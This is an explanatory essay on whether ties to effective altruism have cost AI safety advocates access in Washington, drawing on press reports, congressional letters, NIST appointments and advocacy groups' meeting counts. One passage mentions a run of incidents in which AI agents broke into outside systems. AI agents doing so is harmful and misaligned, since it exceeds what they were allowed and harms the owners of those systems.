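# How much effective altruism ties have cost AI safety advocates in Washington

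## Effective altruism, its links to AI safety groups, and what counts as a cost

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began in Oxford around 2009. Its members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. It first focused on charity for the world's poorest people, and part of it later turned to the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Many AI safety advocates, meaning the people and groups who press the United States government to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, have drawn money, staff or founders from the movement. That connection became a political issue in its own right in September 2026, when the Trump administration began to cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to Gold (2026) in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*. Practitioners had already disagreed for years about whether the connection makes policymakers in Washington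 less willing to listen to AI safety advocates, and by how much.

### From cheap charity to AI

Effective altruism has its philosophical root in a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up money to save a life abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer from the news agency AFP, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to set up GiveWell, which rates charities by the good that a donation does. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income.

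The name came later still, and MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, dates it to a vote among seventeen people on 3 December 2011, during the founding of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and then acting on the findings. "Good" means, as a first approximation, everyone's wellbeing counted equally. MacAskill insists that this describes a project, not a moral rule, so people of most moral outlooks can take part without accepting a duty to give.

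People who rank causes by results may rank them differently once they count future people. GiveWell estimated that the $187 million it directed to malaria nets and medicine in 2021 saved over 36,000 lives, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), which works out at roughly $5,000 a life. Longtermism is the view that effects on people who will live far in the future should weigh heavily in what we do now, and there could be far more of those people than are alive today. Suppose that a trillion people may be born in the future, and that a research project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. In expectation, the research saves a million lives, far more than GiveWell's estimate for the malaria funding. This reasoning is why longtermists are interested in existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of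 humanity's prospects. MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, lists AI systems that seek power among the ways the future could go wrong.

Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a reprinted leader from The Economist, objects to this arithmetic on the grounds that nobody can estimate such quantities with any confidence, and that even a small chance of extinction outweighs everyone alive today. That is a fair objection to longtermism, but people can worry about AI without being longtermists. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody within a few decades has reason enough to act for the sake of people already born. AI safety advocates can therefore reject effective altruism entirely without contradicting themselves, and some do.

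Part of the movement came to prioritise AI, and much of the push came from the rationalists, a neighbouring group that gathered online around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Since the 2000s, as The Standard notes, he has argued that an AI far more intelligent than people might kill them all. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had directed $260 million to risks from advanced AI by October 2022. It took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025 and remains the largest funder with EA ties in the field. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes adherents taking jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed that AI could do great good but might destroy humanity unless somebody found a way to keep it obedient. The rest of the movement kept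 working on malaria and factory farming. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for years received much more money than AI.

The first large blow to effective altruism's name came from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was unrelated to AI policy. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous convert to "earning to give", which means taking a lucrative job in order to donate the proceeds. MacAskill had urged him to do this in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate. By 2022 MacAskill was advising FTX's charitable Future Fund, which had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, as the philosopher and critic Crary (2023) recounts. FTX declared bankruptcy that November. A jury later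 convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The movement lost both a major source of money and a good part of its reputation in November 2022, so the damage to its name is probably not the only cause of any later decline in its influence.

### Kinds of tie

From here on, an EA tie means any link of money, staff, founders or membership between a person or group and effective altruism, whether or not they accept the label. These links vary in strength. A think tank may take a grant from Coefficient Giving but employ nobody familiar with the movement's ideas. A researcher may have spent two years at an EA organisation and left unconvinced. A founder's convictions usually shape an institution more than a grant or an employee's past job does. Calling oneself an effective altruist is the clearest tie, and perhaps the least common among people who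 deal with governments.

Anthropic, the AI company, is the standard example of a group that is hard to classify. Its president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder, who now works at the company, and Bankman-Fried was an early investor. According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Time magazine found deep EA ties among the early staff and funders, but neither Daniela Amodei nor her brother Dario, the chief executive, has identified as an effective altruist. Anthropic is therefore clearly tied to EA if the test is money and staff, but not if the test is what its leaders call themselves.

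People with ties to EA have several reasons to decline the label, and outsiders cannot easily tell which one applies. Under MacAskill's definition, EA is a project with no creed and therefore no membership test, so a person can use its findings for years without joining anything. Some insiders dislike the idea of an EA identity. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit, told AFP at a movement conference that EA is "values-based" and not "identity-based". Others share the worry about AI but have no interest in shrimp welfare or people in the far future. After FTX, and more so after September 2026, ambitious people in Washington also had a strong incentive to say "I'm not an EA", whether or not it was true.

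Opponents count EA ties broadly. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation that the student newspaper published in October 2026, traced ties for the two leaders of a small nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards. It reported that Page Hedley has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015, gave a conference talk in 2016 and held a directorship at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors in the movement. Those are real ties, but the ones it reported for Steven Adler were weaker. He had previously worked at an institute whose founder the newspaper calls an effective altruist, and had donated to a political committee that got most of its money from Anthropic through an intermediary. Many people in AI policy would have EA ties by that standard. But an official deciding whom to meet acts on what he believes about the visitor,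 and a weak tie reported in a newspaper may influence him as much as a salary from an EA organization.

### Five things that "cost" can mean

People who say that the ties were expensive, or cheap, often have different losses in mind. Five are worth keeping apart.

The most familiar cost is the refused meeting, which is also the hardest to document because congressional offices seldom explain why they ignore an email. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom MacAskill lists among the leaders who endorsed the Centre's definition of effective altruism, used to struggle for lawmakers' attention. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, quotes a magazine account of a meeting Soares had with one representative in autumn 2026, which grew until about six members had come through the room. His ties had not changed in the meantime, but alarm about AI had grown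 after a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. The effective altruism label may still have contributed to his earlier trouble, though it was evidently not enough to stop members from meeting him once they were frightened.

Lost appointments and grants are easier to document. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small federal unit that tests frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). He lost the post within days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that a department official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a Washington Post report that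 the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Neither account gives effective altruism as the reason. Anthropic has EA ties, but it was also in a public quarrel with the administration, and a former employee of any firm in that position might have been removed too. Burns's replacement resigned after about three months, and the unit still had no permanent head in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

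A defeated policy is a bigger loss, but its cause is harder to establish. A bill on AI can fail because opponents linked it to effective altruism, but such bills also fail because companies lobby against them, legislators run out of time, or the drafting is poor. A fourth kind of cost is the loss of allies. Many people want AI regulated because of bias, labour conditions or corporate power, and some of them will not work with effective altruists. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good requires working on artificial general intelligence.

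Finally, advocates spend effort defending or concealing their ties, whether by answering reporters, rewriting biographies or explaining to a sceptical staffer who funds them. Robinson told AFP that the movement could do a better job of explaining itself, which is sensible but takes time from other work. Concealment is also risky, because a tie looks worse when a hostile reporter uncovers it than when the group discloses it.

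These losses overlap. A refused meeting may be why a bill lacked a sponsor, so counting both could count the same loss twice.

Groups with ties to effective altruism bear some of the harm from those ties, but they also received the money. Advocates without ties received none and can still suffer by association, chiefly through the label "doomer". This is a hostile name for people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, and critics often use it as if it meant the same as effective altruist. Brad Carson, a co-founder of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained in October 2026 that Trump's allies were trying to smear anyone who promotes meaningful AI regulation, according to World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, a Chinese-language summary of a Washington Post report. According to the same summary, David Sacks, the venture capitalist and Trump adviser, argued that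 professional auditors, not nongovernmental organisations, should oversee AI companies. Such a rule would exclude every nonprofit in the field, whoever had funded it. So even if the ties were a net benefit to the groups that had them, they may not have been one for AI safety advocates as a whole.

### Compared with what?

Every claim about cost compares what happened with what would have happened without the ties. People imagine that alternative in two ways, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. In one, the same people hold the same jobs on the same budgets, but nobody associates them with effective altruism. In the other, the movement never existed, and neither did its money or the careers it inspired.

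Suppose a group with ties to effective altruism asks for 100 meetings a year and gets 40. If the same group had no such ties, it might have got 50, so the ties have lost it ten meetings. Without the movement's money, however, it could have afforded only enough staff to ask for 20 meetings and would have got perhaps ten, so the ties have gained it thirty. Both calculations are correct, but the first bears on whether a group should distance itself from the movement now, and the second on whether the field was better off for having been built this way. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the movement's New York conference in October 2026, had the second question in mind when he told AFP that without "those pioneers" nobody would take AI safety very seriously today. He may be right, but that would not refute a staffer's complaint that the name is poison in his office.

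Even with the comparison fixed, an official's refusal has at least three possible explanations. The effective altruism label may have put him off. He may have disliked the policy and would have refused anyone who asked for it. Or he may have refused because of his party or its funders.

There is some evidence that the effective altruism label itself does harm. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article on the movement's arrival in the capital, reported that some observers thought it had become a cult obsessed with an AI doomsday, and people avoid meeting with groups they see as cults. Ties to the movement can also do harm without the label. In 2022, a political action committee that Bankman-Fried had established spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a candidate with a background in the movement, who lost a Democratic congressional primary in Oregon. One voter had called him "Mr. Creepy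 Funds". People there were bothered by a stranger with a great deal of outside money, and presumably would have been whatever the movement was called.

The policy explanation is strong when advocates ask officials to give up a lot. Scribner describes the administration's argument that the outlook associated with EA would make America fall behind China in AI, and Forlini adds that the administration fears slower AI development could sink the stock market. An official who believes either argument will reject a proposal to slow development even if it comes from someone with no ties to EA. If so, the attack on effective altruism is mostly a convenient way to refuse, and The Economist's leader makes the same point when it accuses the critics of attacking "the nerd" rather than the argument. The attack can still hurt advocates if it persuades undecided officials.

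Party politics and funders complicate both. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, describes a durable marriage of convenience between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley, which gives Republican officials a reason to refuse that is unrelated to philosophy. Effective altruists also lean left; about 70 per cent of respondents did in a 2024 survey that Forlini cites. Hostile officials combine the partisan and philosophical charges. In Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*, an anonymous former official accuses Anthropic in quick succession of sheltering Biden appointees and of being "at the epicenter" of effective altruism. Trump allies also tried to make Dario Amodei, who disclaims the movement, the face of AI "doomerism", as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. If they targeted him because of party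 or policy, dropping the tie to effective altruism would have made no difference.

The explanations predict different things. If offices are reacting to the effective altruism label, two advocates who bring the same request to the same office should get different answers depending on their ties. If offices are reacting to the policy, both advocates should get the same answer, and a milder request should do better. If the answer depends on the office's party or funders, the same advocate with the same request should succeed in one office and fail in another. Few people in Washington have kept records that would allow these comparisons.

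Some practitioners and staffers think the ties denied advocates access that the same people, making the same arguments, could otherwise have had. Others say the damage was small, because lawmakers granted the meetings and passed laws anyway, and because most refusals were about policy or party. Still others concede the damage but argue that the movement's money built more policy capacity (the staff, expertise, organisations and relationships needed for policy work) than association with it destroyed. Critics on the left think the greater loss was among progressives and AI-ethics researchers, who might have been allies but were put off early.

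## The case that the ties closed doors

People who think EA ties closed doors in Washington usually blame effective altruists' manners as well as their ideas. In their account, effective altruists arrived with a lot of money, talked about extinction in offices that dealt with privacy and copyright, and came to look like a sect with a rich patron. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, said in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that he had heard rumours they were "having trouble getting through", partly because people found them arrogant and partly because they demanded radical change in a city used to modest, concrete requests. An anonymous AI and biosecurity researcher said in the same article that frightening talk can impress a policymaker for two meetings, but he will forget the subject if the visitor never brings anything he can do about it.

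Hanson was repeating hearsay, and he ran dislike of the people together with dislike of their requests. Only the first counts towards this case.

### Politico's reporting

Brendan Bordelon, a reporter at Politico, probably did more than anyone to make the ties widely known in Washington. In his October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon fellowship, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and over $15 million that year to RAND, a think tank that has long advised the government.

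The main critics in that article spoke under their own names. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest in fellows working on laws that might benefit their backers, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had once given OpenAI $30 million. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman and former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide where the fellows came from. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a supposedly separate foundation. Two academics, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, objected mainly that the network would distract Congress from the harms of existing AI systems.

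Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Bordelon had found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said they were not expected to hold any particular worldview. The wording had since disappeared from Horizon's page about the fellowship. The change may have been routine editing, but a congressional aide who worries about bad press has to consider how it would look in a headline.

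*DC vs. Silicon Valley* followed at the end of December and dealt more with culture. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said on the record that the movement was a cult, and other observers talked about group houses and polyamory. An anonymous biosecurity researcher, who feared blowback from EA-linked funders, made the harshest political charge, calling the movement's spread "an epic infiltration". Another researcher feared losing funding, and two more feared retaliation from groups that funded their organisations' work. Readers cannot check what the anonymous sources knew or wanted. Still, people who resent a funder but depend on its money have good reason to complain only in private, and some of those complaints may have reached congressional staff but not reporters.

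Politico mostly described success, though. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Bordelon calls a well-known effective altruist, said in an email that he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He later testified to a Senate subcommittee, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Nobody in either article describes losing a meeting because of an EA tie. The closest example is from a Capitol Hill film screening, where Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns of AI catastrophe, urged Representative Ted Lieu to restrict open-source AI. Lieu heard her out but did not commit himself. The doubts he later described to Politico were about her subject. He was unsure about the existential threats and wondered why so few of these groups asked him to regulate facial recognition.

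### Six outsiders who disagreed

Bordelon's work prompted the technology news site VentureBeat to interview six people outside the movement about its influence on AI security policy. The interviews, published in January 2024, produced differing views, which suggests that the effective altruism label had not yet become toxic throughout the policy world.

Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, was hostile to effective altruism, saying that people should question any worldview that morally justifies piling up personal wealth. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs saw thoughtful attention to responsible AI mixed with "less grounded fear-mongering". Both men ran competitors of Anthropic, so they had commercial reasons to dislike a movement close to it. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, found effective altruism unhelpful for policy but denied that anyone could push an ideological agenda through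 his institution. Ian Bremmer of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, defended the motives of people who want to keep the inner workings of AI models secure, but complained that talk of the end of the world makes every other risk seem trivial.

The last two bear more directly on access. Dan deBeaubien, who led AI research at the cybersecurity training company SANS Institute, had heard of effective altruism but thought of it more as an ethical AI organisation, so the label could hardly have put him off. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, said officials had worked on AI risks long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington", and rejected the idea that anyone was duping them. He also stressed that his company, Gladstone AI, had taken no venture capital or philanthropic money. He evidently thought this independence was worth advertising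 to people in government, which is slight evidence that the money had become a liability. None of the six said he had refused to deal with an effective altruist.

### How a tie could cost a group a meeting

People who hold this view believe the ties closed doors in ways that are hard to notice. Suppose an aide has to choose four witnesses for a hearing on AI from a list of twelve plausible experts, one of whom works for a group that takes money from Open Philanthropy.

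A reporter or a rival lobbyist names the funder. The aide may have known about it already, but now anyone who searches for the group will find a story about billionaires and doomsday. She then worries that if the senator relies on the group's witness, a reporter may ask why and the office will have to answer. Senate offices faced some questions like this after October 2023. Senator Todd Young's spokesperson told Politico that his Horizon fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking", and Senator Richard Blumenthal's would not say whether his fellow was helping with a plan to license AI companies.

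So the aide picks a professor with no such story. She loses little, because she had eight names to spare. Nobody writes to the group to explain, and its staff learn about the hearing when the committee announces it. They may think the aide wanted a different kind of expertise, or that their email got lost.

To avoid the group, the aide only needs to think that the tie could cause trouble and that somebody else can do the job. She doesn't need an opinion about effective altruism, and she may even agree with the group about AI. If this is how it works, the ties should do the most harm to groups that officials can easily replace, and little to the few experts an office cannot do without. RAND may have kept its influence for that reason.

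This account explains why so few refusals are on record, but there would also be few on record if few had happened. The argument is stronger where someone in government put an objection in writing, or where a named person stood to lose a job.

### The House letter on research awards

On 14 December 2023, the leaders of the House Science Committee and two of its subcommittees wrote to NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Biden had just directed NIST to set up the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later turned into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Three Republicans and three Democrats signed the letter, according to the announcement from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

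The lawmakers objected partly to the procedure. NIST told committee staff on 2 November that it planned to fund AI safety research at two outside groups, without any visible competition. It did not mention these plans at a public session two weeks later or at a staff briefing in December, as Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. The lawmakers also criticised the field's research, which they said often lacked evidence or peer review, and cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example in a footnote.

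The letter does not name the intended recipients or mention effective altruism. The connection comes from two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a major technology company. They told Politico that RAND was one of the two groups, and that lawmakers and committee staff were worried about its link to Open Philanthropy and its growing focus on existential risk. Technology companies had their own interest in who wrote AI safety standards, though the second source may well have been right. The committee's spokesperson would not confirm or deny that RAND was involved.

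If the sources were right, RAND lost an easy route to federal money. NIST responded that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. Having to compete for a grant is a modest loss, and the lawmakers could have demanded the same of any recipient. The EA tie was at most an unstated reason. Even so, this is the best early example of officials from both parties objecting to work by a group with EA ties. It also fits the mechanism well in one respect, because anyone at RAND who read the letter would have found a complaint about methods that didn't mention who paid for them.

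### The appointment at NIST

Three months later, in March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign because Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was about to take a senior post at the same institute. Their explicit objection was that his association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that the department had rushed his hiring through without telling people.

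VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, so it is hard to judge how serious the threat was. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who spoke on the record, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that Biden's executive order required. But he also understood why scientists used to careful measurement might be uneasy about testing for hypothetical dangers, and said the commerce secretary should reconsider the appointment if it would drive her best people out.

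Gina Raimondo went ahead with the appointment on 16 April, naming Christiano the institute's Head of AI Safety, according to *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Phib, 2024), a post on the movement's online forum. In a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, she described the new leadership team as the best in their fields. The episode brought Christiano some bad publicity and perhaps lost him some goodwill among his new colleagues, but it did not prevent his appointment.

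It is also unclear how much of the staff's objection concerned effective altruism. Christiano had put the chance of an AI catastrophe very high, and the news report on Slashdot attributed the staff's hostility to his "AI doomer" views. A scientist who thinks such estimates are guesswork would object to them whoever made them. But if VentureBeat's sources were accurate, some staff gave his ties to effective altruism as a reason for objecting, which is rare in this record.

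The institute's later troubles are weak evidence of whether the damage lasted. In February 2025 it faced layoffs as part of a wider cut to probationary federal employees. Fortune (2025) reported that the cuts might end the institute, which was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. Nobody had accused the NIST office that handled subsidies for semiconductor factories of ties to effective altruism, yet it had the same problem.

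### Senator Cruz's letters

Letters from Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, provide the clearest link between press coverage and official action. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that he wrote to four federal bodies in July 2024 about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets outside organisations pay the salaries of some temporary government staff. He asked whether AI fellows on such arrangements had carried out Biden's executive order. His letter to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) posted, cited Bordelon's October 2023 article, which had named the funder.

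Cruz described the problem as corporate influence. He argued that large technology companies were using the fellows to shape policy from the inside and hold back competitors, and he named Moskovitz, according to the Washington Examiner's 2026 article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. His argument would apply to any fellow funded by a technology company. He went further in a September letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also posted. The letter listed RAND's Open Philanthropy grants, Matheny's seat on Horizon's board and Matheny's role overseeing Anthropic. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, when its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

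The words "effective altruism" appear once in that letter, in a description of a RAND researcher who had sat on OpenAI's board. Cruz's main accusation was that RAND had helped the Biden administration censor Americans online and was now helping it do the same through AI rules. He gave RAND two weeks to identify everyone who had advised the government on the executive order, along with everyone at RAND who had received pay from another organisation since January 2021. Answering such a demand takes lawyers and staff time, and other think tanks can see that they may face one too. Cruz might have made the same demand over RAND's research on misinformation even if Open Philanthropy had never funded RAND, though the grants gave him more material for his accusations.

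By November, Cruz had turned to foreign influence. In a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland, posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he argued that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group with EA ties, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to disclose it. He did not mention effective altruism. He objected that the group was British, that it worked with the British government's AI Safety Institute, and that it "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", citing its mention of unemployment and inequality as risks.

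As proof of political activity, Cruz listed what the Centre had done in America. Its people had spoken at a Senate forum on AI and lobbied policymakers in Washington. NIST had cited its work several times in draft guidance on the misuse of AI models, and it belonged to the AI Safety Institute's consortium. Cruz was attacking the Centre for having access, and the letter alone took none of that access away. But it exposed the group to a possible investigation and gave officials a reason to hesitate before inviting its staff. Two months later Republicans took control of the Senate and Cruz became the committee's chairman, with power over its hearings, so his opinion of such groups mattered more.

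### Bad press and refused access

Much of what people cite as evidence for lost access is hostile coverage, which is easier to see than a dropped invitation. In March 2024 The Daily Beast attacked "new age ideologues" with growing influence over American AI policy. It suggested that Edouard Harris, who had co-written a report on AI for the State Department, shared the movement's views, although he insisted that he was not an effective altruist. Its evidence was his presence on the rationalist forum LessWrong and his past work with Yudkowsky's institute. But the same article gives examples of access, complaining that the State Department had paid for Harris's report, that the head of Yudkowsky's institute had attended a Senate forum, and that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had asked guests there for their estimates of the chance of doom.

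The coverage continued into 2026. In November 2025, two years after Politico's first article, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* revisited the Horizon fellows. The Examiner's 2026 article returned to Cruz's charges, but added that officials' past ties to a think tank did not mean that its donors had dictated their opinions. Such stories have very likely led at least one cautious aide to cross a name off a list.

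First-person accounts of a toxic brand could settle some of this, but people who might give them have little reason to. An advocate who says publicly that an office dropped him because of his EA ties reveals those ties to every other office and embarrasses a staffer he may need next year. The frankest named account in Politico's series comes from someone outside both Washington and the movement. Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of complex systems at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, had met effective altruists as a student at Berkeley and watched them take over the discussion of "AI safety". Because of that association, he stopped using the phrase for his own work, calling it "a tainted word now", and preferred "systems safety". He does not say that an official ever turned him away.

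## The case that the ties cost little

People who think the ties did little harm have a simpler explanation for why so few refusals are documented: officials seldom refused. Several advocates have published counts of their meetings with lawmakers and staff, and the numbers are large for such small groups. Some lawmakers who turned against strict AI rules also explained why, citing the policy or the supposed danger without mentioning who paid the advocates.

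### Wasil's meetings in 2023

Akash Wasil went to Washington in May 2023 while working at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a widely signed statement that year on the risk of extinction from AI. He had done little policy work before. He sent a short mass email to congressional staffers who handled technology, and within two months he had held 50 to 70 meetings. He described the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an online dialogue by Orpheus (Wasil) and hath.

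Most staffers told Wasil that they had many other priorities and were glad to meet somebody who could explain what a large language model was, though he had expected them to dismiss the risk of extinction as science fiction. Some sent him drafts their offices were working on, and a few introduced him to a total of two members of Congress.

He had an EA tie through his employer, which had received grants from Open Philanthropy. FTX had collapsed six months earlier, so his reception is decent evidence that the scandal had not led congressional offices to turn away people like him. It can't show the effect of the later press coverage, because Politico didn't publish its first article on the Horizon fellows until October.

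Wasil's account also suggests that AI safety advocates had so little access before 2023 because hardly any of them had asked for it. He consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance before he went, and the vast majority had never talked to congressional staffers. Many of them thought such outreach was important and neglected, but one prominent figure told him not to do it. Wasil accepted that clumsy newcomers could damage existing efforts, but he thought this fear had held back too much useful work. If he is right, advocates had never asked for some of the access that people now count as lost.

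He was cautious about interpreting his total. He pointed out that staffers are supposed to be kind and will not tell visitors that a meeting left them with a worse impression of AI safety. He mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, who usually have less influence than a legislative director or chief of staff. About one office in ten was considering a serious role in AI legislation. He estimated that only about four staffers both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help move a bill. His message was also fairly mild, since he usually mentioned loss of control over AI as one danger in a longer list.

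### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy offers a better test, because it lobbied Congress while Politico and Senator Cruz were publicising the ties. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023 to press for binding safety laws. By the spring of 2025 it had held 406 congressional meetings, about four a week, with never more than ten full-time employees. These figures come from an appeal for donations by its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe. He addressed it partly to effective altruists and wrote of "our movement", so the group had EA ties.

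Green-Lowe argued that the Center had got much further than courtesy meetings. He conceded that even the most unwelcome group can get a meeting or two with a junior aide, because offices find it easier to humour such people than to offend them. But legislative directors and committee lawyers met the Center's staff repeatedly and came back to ask for advice. Three senior members' offices accepted the Center's edits to their draft bills, including changes that gave a safety office more power or kept safety officials financially independent. Three offices quoted its endorsements in their press releases.

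The House Science Committee, whose leaders had questioned NIST's planned AI safety awards in December 2023, also linked to the Center's endorsements of several bills. Whatever its leaders thought of RAND's funding, the committee did not shun every group with similar ties.

There are reasons to discount some of this. Green-Lowe was writing with 30 days left to find money, and he withheld the names of the three offices that took his edits because naming them would have broken Washington's norms. None of the edited bills became law. He blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, which is plausible, but the Center still influenced only drafts.

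Green-Lowe also conceded that when the Center started, reporters treated the field as a naive or corrupt project of billionaires with vested interests, and that the Center's staff had to cultivate journalists to change that. The ties therefore made extra work for the staff. He believed that this work had succeeded and that the press now portrayed AI safety advocates as heroes. He was too optimistic, given that the Washington Examiner revived the story of the Horizon fellows in November 2025.

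The Center had closed by then. Its leaders blamed a lack of funding and argued that AI safety donors spent too much on research and too little on people who would take the research to Congress. Some donors feared that clumsy advocacy would make AI safety a partisan issue or take up time that staffers could give to better groups. The Center itself had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two founding members amid disagreements over its direction.

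Congress had little to do with the closure. The Center was still getting meetings when it ran out of money, and the donors who turned it down were concerned about AI risk, some of them presumably with EA ties of their own. The closure was still a loss, because relationships with staffers lapse when the people who built them leave.

### ControlAI's 140 lawmakers

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligent AI, has published a detailed count of its briefings to more than 140 lawmakers, but those lawmakers were British. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians in person and 14 with their staff alone. Members of the House of Commons made up 42 per cent of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35 per cent.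 The rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) covers the first half of the campaign, which was also British.

In the United States, ControlAI reports briefing over 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025 but doesn't say how many were members, so most could have been junior aides. In Canada, the group's only representative briefed over 135 lawmakers, according to *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026). Adding the three countries' figures together would give an impressive total but little information about Washington, where reporters and a senator had spent years telling people to be suspicious of effective altruism.

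When ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to staffers and members of the British Parliament, they all warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Over 100 parliamentarians have since supported the statement. People who work in politics can be confidently wrong about what will repel politicians, so Washington insiders who say the EA name repels them may be wrong too.

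Support has been slower to turn into law. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* credits the group's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Eleven British MPs sponsored an amendment that would create binding powers over catastrophic AI risk, but the House of Commons had not considered it when the assessment *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

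ControlAI presents itself as a nonpartisan campaign against superintelligence, and its aim is more drastic than anything the Center for AI Policy asked for. Its ties to effective altruism are hard to classify. Its staff publish on LessWrong, the kind of link The Daily Beast held against Edouard Harris, but by a stricter test, such as whether its leaders call themselves effective altruists, it may have no tie at all.

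### September 2026

Nate Soares told Matt Stieb of Intelligencer, part of New York magazine, that the members who came to his crowded meeting were "frantically asking a bunch of questions", including how much time was left and what they should do (thezvi reproduces the passage). He thought it was the first time they had asked such things. His institute has some of the oldest links to effective altruism of any group in the field, but none of his visitors seems to have minded.

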